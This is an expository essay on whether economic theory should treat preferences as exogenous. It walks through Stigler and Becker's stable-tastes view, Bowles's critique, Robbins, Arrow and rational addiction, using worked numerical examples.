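# Exogenous preferences in economic theory and the endogenous-preference critique

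## What economists mean by preferences, beliefs and given tastes

In economics, a preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes. Together with the person's beliefs and the limits on what they can do, it explains what they choose. Most economic models treat preferences as exogenous, meaning that the models take them as inputs and do not explain them. A preference is endogenous when the model explains it as an effect of something else in the model, such as prices, institutions or past choices.

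The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought economists could get very far by treating preferences as inputs. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and looking to prices or incomes to explain any difference in behaviour. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and other institutions shape what people want, and that economists who ignore this can neither predict the effects of a policy accurately nor evaluate them coherently. The two sides mostly share a model of choice. Some of the confusion between them comes from the word "given", which can mean at least four things.

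### The standard model

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, describes the model, in which constraints, beliefs and preferences determine a choice. Constraints rule out options, as when the shop has no bread or the bread costs too much. Beliefs cover which options are available and what each would lead to. Preferences rank the options, and the person chooses the highest-ranked one she thinks she can have. Deliberation plays little part because she already has the ranking when she faces the choice.

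The ranking must be complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Real people break these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* includes the case of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Economists keep transitivity anyway, partly because it simplifies the theory and partly because breaking it looks costly. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with the option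 she started with, having lost the fees.

If a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous (continuity is a technical condition that any finite list of options meets), a utility function can represent it by assigning higher numbers to options higher in the ranking. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 7 and 0. Utility in this sense isn't pleasure or anything else that people in the model try to increase. Earlier economists mostly did use the word to mean pleasure. According to a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this changed with Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of more and less because no one could measure quantities of pleasure accurately.

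Uncertainty needs a richer scale. When a person doesn't know what an action will lead to, economists treat the action as a lottery over outcomes. They add an independence condition: if two lotteries differ in only one prize, the preference between the lotteries has to match the preference between those prizes. Utilities then behave like temperatures, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit but meaningful gaps, and the expected utility of an action is an average weighted by probability:

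EU(action) = p₁ × u(outcome₁) + p₂ × u(outcome₂) + …

The probabilities represent the person's beliefs, and the utilities represent her preferences over outcomes. Leonard Savage derived both together from conditions on preferences between actions.

### Three reasons to walk past the umbrellas

In *Framing Decision Problems*, Richard Bradley, a philosopher of decision theory, illustrates such a calculation with the choice of whether to take an umbrella, which depends on how much better it is to stay dry than to get wet and how likely it is to rain. If the umbrella also has a price, the example covers all three parts of the model.

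Suppose Maya walks to work past a kiosk that sells umbrellas that last one day. Arriving dry is worth 10 to her, arriving wet is worth 0, and each pound she spends subtracts 1. On the first morning, an umbrella costs £4 and the chance of rain is one half. Buying gives her 10 − 4 = 6 for certain, and not buying gives her (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 on average, so she buys. Each of the following examples changes one thing about that first morning.

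| Case | Price | Chance of rain | u(dry) | u(wet) | Buying | Not buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First morning | £4 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Dearer umbrella | £6 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Better forecast | £4 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| New liking for rain | £4 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 11 |

In general, Maya buys when

price < (chance of rain) × [u(dry) − u(wet)].

Each change affects a different term of that inequality, but in every case an observer sees her walk past the kiosk.

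When the price of the umbrella rises from £4 to £6, only Maya's options change. She can now be dry and £6 poorer but not dry and £4 poorer, and she still ranks those two outcomes against each other, and against all others, as she did before. When the forecast improves, her ranking of actions changes. She no longer prefers buying the umbrella at £4 to risking the rain, though she likes being dry as much as before. Her ranking of the outcomes themselves changes only when she comes to enjoy getting wet.

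Maya's liking for being dry is a taste, or fundamental preference, which is a preference over basic outcomes that doesn't depend on beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. Her wish for an umbrella is a derived preference, which follows from her tastes and beliefs. Offering her a free umbrella would distinguish a change in her tastes from a change in price or beliefs. She would take it on the day umbrellas are expensive and on the day the forecast is better, but refuse it once she likes the rain. This test works because we know Maya's beliefs. An observer who had to infer both her beliefs and her tastes from the same few choices would find it much harder to tell them apart.

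Most preferences, in the ordinary sense of the word, are derived from a person's aims and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nobody prefers coffee to tea as such. A customer may prefer drinking coffee while a merchant prefers stocking tea, and whether someone wants wood or bricks depends on whether she is making a fire or a wall. A shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities will stop buying it if she loses that belief, even though she cares about her teeth as much as before.

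Hausman is right that this makes it awkward for textbooks to call preferences "given". If every preference were given, an economist could explain a purchase only by reporting that the buyer preferred to make it. But when a company settles a lawsuit, economists can predict that investors will want its shares more or less than before, because they can trace the wish for the shares to a wish for higher returns and a belief about the company. They therefore already have a theory of how derived preferences form and change, and if they take anything as given, it is tastes.

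Some economists would reject this whole picture. *Preference Identification* (2018) contrasts economists who think an agent "has" a preference and consults it when choosing with economists for whom preferences are just choices. The choice-only view goes back to Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid consumer theory of unobservable mental states. A theorem supports it. If a person's choices are consistent enough, one can construct from them a complete and transitive ranking that she acts as if she were following. But Hausman objects that this ranking needn't be her preference. Romeo drinks poison in the tomb, though he could in fact elope with Juliet, because he thinks she is dead and not because he prefers death to eloping. This objection seems decisive for a debate about whether tastes change, since an economist who defines preferences by choices and leaves out beliefs can say only that Maya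 stopped buying umbrellas, not whether she saw a better forecast or came to like rain.

### Four things "given" can mean

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, separate two claims that are usually made together. In the standard theory, preferences are fixed, meaning that the agent never changes her fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes, and exogenously given, meaning that the theory can't explain how they formed. A third claim, from Stigler and Becker, is that tastes are much the same in everyone. A fourth, from the economist Ken Binmore, is that tastes are independent of beliefs and of what is feasible. Any one of these claims can be true when the other three are false.

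Preferences are exogenous when a model takes them as given and does not explain them. Exogeneity therefore describes the model more than the people in it. In a model of one day's trading in a fish market, for example, the economist writes down how much each buyer wants mackerel that day and works out the price. The buyers' tastes may differ, may have been different last month, and may exist largely because mackerel was the only fish they could ever afford. The model doesn't explain any of this, so within it the tastes are exogenous.

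A preference can change within a model and still be exogenous. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of models in which preferences vary randomly over time. With exogenous dynamics, a person's choices don't affect how her preferences change, whereas with endogenous evolution, her past choices affect her later preferences. The endogenous models allow patterns of choice that the exogenous ones can't produce.

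*Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) contains about as plain a model of an endogenous taste as one could ask for. A worker can enter occupation a, which pays w_a, or occupation b, which pays w_b. Her taste is a number θ between 0 and 1, and she picks a when

θ × w_a > (1 − θ) × w_b.

Equivalently, she picks a when θ is above w_b / (w_a + w_b). With equal wages the cut-off is one half. If the wage in a then doubles, the cut-off falls to one third, and workers with θ between one third and one half switch to a because it pays more, although their tastes haven't changed. In a model with exogenous preferences, that would be the only effect, because the spread of θ across workers is fixed in advance. In this paper the spread of θ depends on the two wages, and is symmetric when they are equal and lopsided when they aren't. A pay rise in a therefore changes both the cut-off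 and where workers' tastes lie relative to it.

Bowles insists on distinguishing those two effects and offers a way to do so in principle. A preference that someone has really acquired continues to explain her behaviour in situations other than the one that produced it. If wages become equal again, a worker whose θ stayed at 0.4 returns to b, while one whose θ rose from 0.4 to 0.6 during the good years stays in a.

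**Unchanging.** Suppose children in a coastal village grow up eating fish because nothing else is available, and they come to love it for life. Children in an inland village do the same with mutton. Adult tastes never change in either village, but they differ between the two, they depend on what was available in childhood, and a model that includes childhood diets explains them.

Tastes can be shared without being stable or exogenous. If a town has one radio station and everybody comes to like whatever song it plays most that month, all the listeners have the same taste at any moment. But that taste changes monthly and depends on what is available to hear, and a model that includes the playlist explains it.

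Tastes can be **independent** of news and prices even if they change, vary between people and can be explained. Bradley notes that a blow to the head could change even a taste that no information would affect. Suppose head injuries leave some patients indifferent to coffee they used to love, and a doctor's model predicts which ones. The model explains the change in taste, but neither news nor a change in the price of coffee contributed to it.

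Independence is the hardest of the four to pin down. Binmore calls it Aesop's Principle, and Bradley argues that it is plainly wrong about preferences in general, because what a diner believes about the freshness of the fish ought to affect which restaurant she prefers. Binmore means it to cover only intrinsic preferences, those that nothing a person could learn would change. But this restriction makes the principle nearly true by definition, and Bradley doubts that people have any such preferences. Even a preference for wealth, good looks or health could change if a person learned that having them would arouse enough envy to get her killed.

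The same doubt applies to Maya's case. If she likes being dry only because she thinks wet clothes give people colds, then that preference is derived, and her underlying taste is for being well. How many preferences one has to trace back through to reach a taste depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. For most purposes an economist can probably stop earlier than Bradley's argument suggests, at preferences that don't rest on any belief that varies within the problem, but then what counts as a taste depends partly on where the modeller stops.

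Textbook economics usually assumes only that tastes are unexplained and roughly stable over the period being studied. Hausman treats even the stability as a device for making the theory usable, since changing one's mind isn't irrational. Stigler and Becker make two much stronger assumptions, that tastes don't change and that everyone has the same ones. Evidence that two people simply like different things therefore counts against Stigler and Becker but not against the textbook approach. Evidence that tastes drift with age counts against the claim that they are unchanging. To show that an economist is wrong to treat tastes as exogenous, a critic has to show that they respond to what the economist is studying, such as a wage, a tax or the opening of a market.

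Authors differ greatly in how broadly they use the word "preference". Freese's *Preferences* (2008) lists more than a dozen related terms that social scientists use for wants, from appetites and drives to values and aspirations. In a narrow sense, a preference is a liking, such as for strawberry ice cream over coffee ice cream. Hausman takes preferences to be total evaluations, which cover everything that bears on a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. In everyday speech, Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends but stays in because she promised to babysit; an economist would say that she prefers to stay in, given her promise. Preferences in this sense need not be selfish. Bowles uses the word more broadly still, to cover all the reasons for behaviour that belong to the person, except her beliefs and capacities. His list includes moral commitments, habits, addictions and the way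 a person construes her situation. A change in how people construe a situation therefore counts as a change of preference for Bowles, though it may not change what Stigler and Becker call tastes.

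## The case for leaving tastes outside economic theory

Economists treated wants as given long before Stigler and Becker claimed that tastes are alike in everyone. The usual reason was the modest one that explaining wants was another science's job. The British economist Lionel Robbins, in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), defined economics as the study of what people do when the means to their ends are scarce. On his definition, it was not the economist's job to rank the ends themselves as noble or base.

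### Wants as data

Robbins imagines a community of sybarites who live for the pleasures of the senses until a preacher like Savonarola, the fifteenth-century friar, turns them into ascetics. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain both changes with existing tools, because only demand has changed. Why the sybarites found the preacher persuasive is a question for psychologists, or perhaps physiologists.

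So Robbins accepted that tastes change, but he thought an economist could work out the consequences of a conversion without being able to explain it. The example suits his argument because Savonarola comes from outside the economy. Suppose instead that wine became so expensive that the sybarites gradually lost their taste for it. The price would then have changed the tastes that help determine it, and an economist who took those tastes as given would miss part of what happened.

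Leaving psychology to psychologists also protected economics from changes of fashion in psychology. Early utility theorists such as Jevons and Edgeworth had tied their work to a theory of pleasure and pain, and critics repeatedly claimed that economics needed rewriting because psychology had changed. Robbins replied that economic theory needed only the fact that people can rank alternatives. But he disagreed with economists who wanted to ignore mental states and study only observable behaviour, because today's prices depend partly on the prices people expect tomorrow, and watching market behaviour doesn't reveal those expectations.

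Milton Friedman defended leaving tastes outside economic theory as a division of labour. "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants", he wrote, in a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Psychologists would study that, while economists traced the consequences of any given set of wants. Friedman added that this abstraction, like any other, must be justified by what it explains and predicts. Albert and Hahnel accept that test but expect the practice to fail it, at least when economists compare whole economic systems. Their doubt seems fair, because the division of labour works only if each side can finish its job without the other. If wages shape what workers want, psychologists need economists to explain the wages, and economists need psychologists to predict how workers will respond.

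Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), took preferences as given for a different purpose. He wanted to know whether a society could combine its members' rankings into a ranking of its own. Majority voting can fail to produce one. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

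Arrow looked for a rule that would always combine people's rankings of the options into a consistent ranking for society. He required that an option never lose ground because people came to like it more, and that society's choice among any set of options depend only on how people rank those options. He also required that no social preference be fixed regardless of what people prefer, and that no one person's preferences always prevail. He proved that when there are at least three options, and people may rank them in any order, no rule can meet all these requirements.

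Arrow's theory takes people's rankings as given, however they came to hold them. He contrasted this approach with an older one, on which the good of society exists independently of what its members want and philosophers are best placed to discover it. People had used that idea to justify rule by an elite. Arrow's preferred way around his theorem was to drop the requirement that the rule for combining individual rankings work for a wide range of them. This means supposing that people's ethical norms are similar enough for a consistent social ranking to exist. But whether they are that similar depends on how people acquire them.

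### Four arguments for the practice

Bowles rejects treating preferences as exogenous but accepts most of the arguments for doing so. He says the practice gives economists a simple common framework for many questions, and reflects both a sensible suspicion of attempts to engineer people's minds and how little anyone knows about the way institutions affect preferences. He also thinks it keeps out ad hoc explanations and utopians who avoid hard questions about scarcity by assuming that human nature will change. He denies that the assumption is realistic, but this is consistent with accepting those arguments, since a working rule can be useful without being true.

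Fixed tastes make it possible to predict what people will do when prices or circumstances change. In the umbrella example, suppose that when the chance of rain is one half, Maya buys at any price below £5 and refuses at any price above it. An economist can infer that being dry instead of wet is worth £10 to her, since 0.5 × 10 = 5, and predict that she will pay up to £8 when the chance of rain is 0.8. If a bad forecast also changed how much she minded getting wet, her earlier purchases would be a poor guide to what she would pay. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* points out that firms also rely on consumers' wants being fairly stable, because they produce well ahead of demand.

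But economists can make predictions without assuming that tastes are fixed. If they know how workers' tastes respond to wages, they can include the response in their forecasts. The economist C. C. von Weizsäcker, whom Albert and Hahnel quote, warned that economists risk false predictions if they ignore how tastes are affected by advertising, other people's consumption or a person's own past consumption. Albert and Hahnel give the example of piano lessons, which make a child more likely to prefer classical concerts to rock concerts in later life. If a city subsidised lessons, an economist who assumed fixed tastes might correctly predict how many more lessons families would buy that year but underestimate the audience for classical concerts twenty years later. The predictive argument for assuming fixed tastes is therefore good for short periods, but weaker the longer people have to adapt.

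The argument about ad hoc explanation is probably the best of the four. An economist who can assume that tastes changed whenever he likes can explain anything. He could say that umbrella sales fell because people stopped minding the rain. If he has to hold tastes fixed, he must look for a price or a forecast that he missed, and other people can check whether he is right. But this objection applies only to changes of taste that nobody can test. The claim that piano lessons make people like concerts is testable, because it specifies which experience changes tastes and in which direction. Holding tastes fixed also doesn't rule out ad hoc explanation, since an economist can still explain why a man burns his savings by assuming that he has always liked fires.

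Taking wants as given can also be a way of respecting them. Robbins discusses Sir Josiah Stamp, whose railway company had decided against demolishing a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham to make room for sidings. Stamp argued that attention to beauty increases economic welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathises with the aim but thinks the argument is wishful. In his view, people sometimes have to choose between bread and a lily, and they shouldn't tell themselves that the lily will bring more bread. An economist who takes ends as given doesn't need a material excuse for the lily, because it is enough that people want it.

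*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues that leaving tastes outside economic theory is less neutral than it looks, because Robbins sets ends aside only by concentrating on minimising cost. Arrow gives an example that makes neutrality look difficult for another reason. A landowner's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds is formally no different from his distaste for the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Most people would let the smoke count in social policy and ignore the heathens, but Arrow insists that any decision about which preferences count is a value judgment. Counting all of them is also a value judgment. Leaving tastes out of the theory also doesn't protect them from influence. If schools shape what children grow up to want, they will go on doing so whether or not the economists advising the government have a model of it.

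The remaining argument for leaving tastes outside the theory is that economists don't know enough about how they form. Bowles agreed in 1998 that researchers knew surprisingly little about this, and he compared the theory of cultural evolution to the theory of natural selection before biologists combined it with Mendel's genetics. But Darwin made a lot of progress without knowing how parents pass on traits. Ignorance is a good reason to be unsure how much a policy will change tastes, but it gives little reason to assume the change is exactly zero. That assumption is also a guess, even if it is often convenient.

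### The fox and the grapes

All four arguments concern what economists should put in their models. Binmore's *Rational Decisions* (2008) instead applies Aesop's Principle to the people being modelled. Under this principle, their preferences, beliefs and available options must not influence one another.

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He has let what is feasible affect what he believes. He would also break the rule if he decided that the grapes must be within reach because he wanted them so badly, since his preferences would then have affected his beliefs. And if he admitted that they were sweet but stopped liking sweet grapes because he couldn't have any, feasibility would have changed his tastes. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* presents this kind of adjustment as a problem for utilitarians.

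In the formula for expected utility, the rule keeps the list of actions, the probabilities and the utilities separate. Removing an action must not change the utilities of the other actions' outcomes, and changing a probability must not change a utility. The comparison of Maya's mornings depended on this separation, because it would have been useless if a more expensive umbrella had also made her fond of rain.

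The rule is false as a description of how people behave. People do talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, as the fox does in the fable. Whether the rule is a norm of rationality depends on which part is meant. The ban on wishful thinking is hard to dispute, since a fox who believes he can reach the grapes because he wants to will keep jumping and missing. The ban on letting feasibility affect beliefs needs an exception for cases where feasibility is evidence. If farmers put their highest fences round their best vines, a fox who can't reach the grapes has some reason to think they are sweet.

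The case for keeping tastes independent of what is feasible is weaker. A fox who comes to prefer the blackberries he can reach has made no mistake about the world, and he enjoys his food more. He becomes harder to predict, because his current choices no longer show what he would choose if he could reach different food, but that is mostly a problem for the person modelling him. For tastes, Binmore's rule looks more like a condition that makes the standard model work than a requirement of reason. Arrow builds the condition in by assuming that a person compares every pair of options before she learns which ones she can have.

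Arrow thinks that tastes for things nobody can have should play no part in dividing up the things people can have. Suppose a society divides its bread and wine in a way that everyone considers fair, with more wine and less bread going to the people who love wine. If all the wine is then destroyed, Arrow thinks the wine-lovers should not get more than an equal share of the bread as compensation. He offers this as his own value judgment.

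### The same tolerance for beliefs

A critic can accept everything Robbins wrote about tastes and still think economists took the idea too far. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, describe how economic theory reduced rationality to consistency. The theory allows almost any utility function, and no mathematical condition on its shape implies, for example, that it is irrational not to save for retirement. This spared economists an endless argument about what people ought to want and let them apply one theory to very different people. They then treated beliefs the same way, counting anyone who meets Savage's conditions as rational, whatever probabilities she assigns.

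Gilboa and his co-authors describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. Then he fails his exams. He updates his belief by Bayes's rule:

P(brilliant | fails) = P(fails | brilliant) × P(brilliant) / P(fails).

Since he gave "brilliant" a probability of 1, his chance of failing is the same as a brilliant student's. The two terms cancel, so his probability of being brilliant stays at 1, and he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. Suppose another student was only 99% sure, and thought that brilliant students fail 1% of the time and others 50% of the time. His confidence would drop to about 66% after one failure and about 4% after another. The first student is deluded, even though both students' beliefs are consistent.

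Tastes don't seem open to criticism as mistaken in the way beliefs are. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, a rational person may like or dislike the smell of tobacco, but she can't believe that smoking is harmless. Someone who buys a painting may be wrong about how likely it is to be stolen, but not about which painting pleases her more. Economists may be able to require only that her tastes be consistent, but they should require more than consistency of her beliefs.

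Consistency can be too strict a standard of rationality. Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin you have tossed 1,000 times, getting 500 heads, with a stranger's coin you know nothing about. The standard theory requires a probability of heads for each, and symmetry suggests one half for both. The theory treats the two figures alike, though only the first is backed by a good deal of evidence. Most real uncertainties, such as whether a war will break out, lack even that symmetry. Someone who declines to name an exact probability may then be more reasonable than someone who picks a number and sticks to it consistently.

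Explanations based on changed beliefs can be as ad hoc as those based on changed tastes. An economist who isn't allowed to say that Maya walked past the kiosk because she stopped minding the rain can still say that she became certain, for no reason, that the day would be dry. Fixing tastes therefore prevents ad hoc explanations only if something also ties beliefs to evidence, and consistency alone doesn't do that.

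## Stigler and Becker's case for stable and universal tastes

Robbins and Friedman thought economists should stop when they reached people's wants and leave the rest to psychologists, but Stigler and Becker thought they should never stop there. If fewer people in a town go to church than ten years ago, an economist who follows Robbins can say that the town has lost its taste for religion and leave others to explain why. Stigler and Becker would want the economist to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, such as a rise in what people can earn on a Sunday morning.

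The title of Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". The saying usually means that an argument is over once it comes down to two people wanting different things. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, so there is no more reason to argue about them than about the Rocky Mountains. Becker had already applied this assumption to rich and poor people, and to different cultures, in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976). It covers basic aims such as health and prestige but not the goods people buy, so two people could share every taste even if one spends her money on opera and the other on skis.

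Stigler and Becker didn't think anyone could prove that tastes are stable and the same for everyone. They wanted economists to judge the assumption by how much it helped them explain, and they admitted that anyone could list things it hadn't explained yet, such as why so few Jews farm. Their late colleague Reuben Kessel had suggested that people who have often had to flee invest in skills they can take with them instead of land. He thus attributed the pattern to a low expected return on land, without assuming a dislike of farming.

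### Households that make what they want

Stigler and Becker relied on a theory of household production, in which people don't get utility directly from the things they buy. They use goods, time and skill to make what they finally want, which Becker called commodities. If Z₁ to Z_m are the commodities, the household maximises

U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, human capital, other inputs).

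The function U stays the same over time and is much the same for everyone, but the functions f and the inputs people have available for them can differ.

Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, gives the example of a delicious home-cooked meal. It takes food, a stove and time, but without what he calls cooking capital, these don't guarantee that the meal will be delicious. Suppose the ingredients cost £6 and the cook could earn £20 an hour. Counting her time, dinner costs £26 for a beginner who needs an hour and £16 for a practised cook who needs half an hour. These are shadow prices, what it costs each of them to produce one more dinner. If a restaurant charges £22 for a dinner just as good, the beginner will eat out and the practised cook will eat at home, even though they like good food equally.

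Stigler and Becker also redefine income. They start from "full income", the most money a household could earn from its time and other resources, and adjust it for shadow prices instead of market prices. Someone who learns to cook therefore becomes richer in real terms without earning more.

### Music and heroin

Alfred Marshall noticed that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. This looks like an exception to the rule that each extra unit of a good gives less satisfaction than the one before. Marshall said the rule held only if a person's character and tastes stayed the same. Stigler and Becker thought they could explain this pattern without any change in tastes. In their account, listening builds consumption capital, the skill and experience that make later listening more rewarding.

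Suppose Nadia earns £20 an hour, and an hour of listening gives her one unit of enjoyment. If her time is the only cost, the shadow price of a unit is

wage / enjoyment produced per hour = 20 / 1 = £20.

After some years of concerts, her music capital has doubled and she gets two units of musical enjoyment from an hour, so the price of a unit falls to £10. She consumes more musical enjoyment for the same reason she would buy more apples at half the price.

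Whether she spends more time listening to music depends on her elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount of enjoyment she wants from it responds to the price of that enjoyment. With a constant elasticity of 2, halving the price multiplies the enjoyment she wants by 2² = 4. Each unit takes half as long as before, so her listening time doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, her enjoyment rises by a factor of only √2, about 1.41, so her listening time falls by about 30%.

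Heroin works the opposite way in Stigler and Becker's model. Using it runs down a stock of "euphoric capital", so the same dose later produces less euphoria. Suppose a dose costs £20 and at first yields one unit of euphoria. Once the user's capital has halved, a unit takes two doses and costs £40. If his price elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, he consumes about 30% less euphoria, but he needs twice as much heroin for each unit, so his heroin use rises by about 41%.

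| Change in capital | Shadow price | Elasticity | Enjoyment or euphoria | Time or doses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music capital doubles | £20 to £10 | 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Music capital doubles | £20 to £10 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Euphoric capital halves | £20 to £40 | 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| Euphoric capital halves | £20 to £40 | 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

Stigler and Becker concluded that addicts' use grows because their demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with. This reverses the common view that addiction makes people respond weakly to price.

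These sums leave out the effect of today's consumption on tomorrow's costs. If an hour of music now will save Nadia time worth £4 later, the full cost of that hour's enjoyment is £16, not £20. This gives her a reason to listen a lot while she is young and has many years ahead to use the skill. Heroin's future effect is a cost, which the user has to add to the price of the dose. Some people never try it because they foresee this cost. Others foresee it and use heroin anyway, and Stigler and Becker accept the uncomfortable implication that stopping them would make them worse off.

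Stigler and Becker also suggested a way to tell the two kinds of addiction apart. If someone's use of a good grows with exposure, elastic demand suggests a beneficial addiction and inelastic demand a harmful one. But the table shows that the model can fit every combination of rising or falling use and elastic or inelastic demand by making the hidden capital grow or shrink, so the test can classify addictions but can't refute the theory.

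Other economists have complained about this freedom. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between supposing that music changes the taste for music and supposing that it changes music's ability to relax people. Jacobs also quotes Joel Sobel's objection that the modeller can freely choose the amount of capital, the production functions and even the commodities. Jacobs concludes that without more structure the theory is practically irrefutable, and so no better than saying that tastes change arbitrarily.

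I think that is right about the theory in its pure form, but evidence from outside economics can supply some of the structure. Doctors know that heroin users develop tolerance, so the same dose has less effect. This implies that euphoric capital falls with use, and the model then makes the risky prediction that heroin use will grow with exposure only among people whose demand for euphoria is inelastic. For music, the equivalent would be a measure of listening skill that didn't depend on how much people chose to listen.

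### Custom, advertising and fashion

People often stick to old habits when circumstances change, and Stigler and Becker explain this by the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper buys a £4 item every week. Finding the cheapest shop takes £8 worth of her time, and if she stays with that shop, the price she pays creeps up by 1% with each purchase. She can search every week, or search now and then and otherwise buy from habit. The best number of purchases between searches is approximately

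√(2 × cost of a search / (price × rate of increase)) = √(16 / 0.04) = 20.

She therefore searches about every twenty weeks. If her wage doubles, raising the cost of a search to £16, she waits about 28 weeks. Her shopping becomes more habitual, even though she likes her shop no more than before.

Old people may change their ways less than young people for a similar reason. Suppose a new trade costs £30,000 to learn and raises a worker's earnings by £2,000 a year. The training takes 15 years to pay for itself, so it makes sense at 25 but not at 60. Stigler and Becker can explain this without assuming that the older worker is more attached to tradition. But if an employer paid the whole cost of retraining, including lost wages, and older workers still turned it down much more often than young ones, a difference in tastes would start to look like the better explanation.

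Their account of advertising opposes that of John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought advertisers create wants. A person who doesn't know that some berries contain vitamin C won't eat them to prevent scurvy, however much she wants to avoid it. Stigler and Becker treat an advertisement as another source of such knowledge, "real or fancied", which changes how much of a commodity people think they are getting from a product. If each unit of a product seems to yield g units of the commodity, then

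shadow price of the commodity = price of the product / g.

If people buy a £100 bracelet for prestige and advertising raises g from 1 to 1.25, the price of a unit of prestige falls from £100 to £80. Their desire for the bracelet, a derived preference, grows because they have new beliefs, whether or not these are true, but their taste for prestige stays the same.

Stigler and Becker insist that their account makes different predictions from the conventional theory and so is more than a change of language. In the conventional theory, firms in a perfectly competitive market gain nothing by advertising. In theirs, the jeweller may be the only maker of his bracelet and still compete with everyone who sells prestige, including the makers of large cars and expensive furs. If competition fixes the price of prestige at £100 a unit, the campaign lets him charge £125. If he had less competition, the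 extra prestige he sold might push its price down to £90, and he could charge only £112.50. Advertising is therefore more profitable when the market for the commodity is more competitive.

This is a real and surprising prediction, but it isn't clear that it depends on stable tastes. Stigler and Becker assume that even a firm with many close competitors can make its product stand out, and they admit in a footnote that the result might fail if competition made this harder. Someone who thinks advertising changes tastes could also use the same calculation to predict the same sales. She would say that the campaign made people like each bracelet 25% more as a source of prestige, and put g in the utility function instead of the production function. Rosenberg, in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of the conventional one, which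 seems accurate here.

Stigler and Becker's better argument is against ad hoc explanation. They add that a change of taste can shift demand in any direction, whereas a lower price must lead people to want more. This constraint is looser because no one can observe the price of a unit of prestige.

Stigler and Becker argue that tastes can stay stable even as fashions change. In their account, people follow fashion because they want social distinction, and the clothes that provide it have to keep changing. This explains why fashion is strongest in goods that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon. There are no fashions in car pistons, which are hidden, and fashions change faster in furniture than in houses, which last longer.

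Stigler and Becker write a person's distinction as the sum of what her social surroundings give her and what she adds by her own efforts. Suppose Clara gets 80 units from her surroundings and 20 from her clothes. When her income rises, she wants 110 units in total. That is only 10% more, but the increase has to come entirely from her clothes, which must now provide 30 units instead of 20. This would make fashion a luxury even if distinction were not. If her neighbours also get richer and dress better, her surroundings may give her only 70 units, and she would need 40 from her clothes to reach 110. They therefore expected people in the United States to give more attention to fashion than people in India, even with identical tastes. The explanation works well for how much people spend on fashion but is less helpful about why hems go up one year and down another.

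### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the heroin example into a full theory. They assume people follow a consistent plan to maximise their utility over time. They call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Her past consumption forms a stock that gradually fades. If the good is harmful, as cigarettes are, a larger stock makes her worse off but can also make her want the next cigarette more. The full price of that cigarette is what she pays in the shop plus the value of the harm it will do her later.

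Near a steady level of consumption, she is potentially addicted if

(σ + 2δ) × k > h.

Here σ is the rate at which a person discounts the future, δ is the rate at which the effects of past smoking fade, k measures how much a larger stock raises the extra benefit of smoking, and h measures how quickly the extra harm grows as the stock builds up. Suppose δ is 0.3, k is 2 and h is 1.5. For a patient person with σ = 0.05, the left side is 0.65 × 2 = 1.3, which is less than 1.5, so that person isn't potentially addicted. For an impatient person with σ = 0.25, the left side is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, which is more than 1.5, so that person is potentially addicted.

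Becker and Murphy use this result to explain why some people are more prone to harmful addictions than others, and they suggest that educated people smoke less partly because they are more patient. This is hard to reconcile with the 1977 paper, in which Stigler and Becker said that assuming people discount the future had not clarified any significant behaviour, and that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply a discount rate of zero. Becker and Murphy can keep time preferences neutral by treating people with few years left as if they discounted the future, but that doesn't help to explain why two 30-year-olds with different schooling smoke different amounts. If patience is a taste, Becker and Murphy still assumed that tastes are stable but no longer that everyone shares them.

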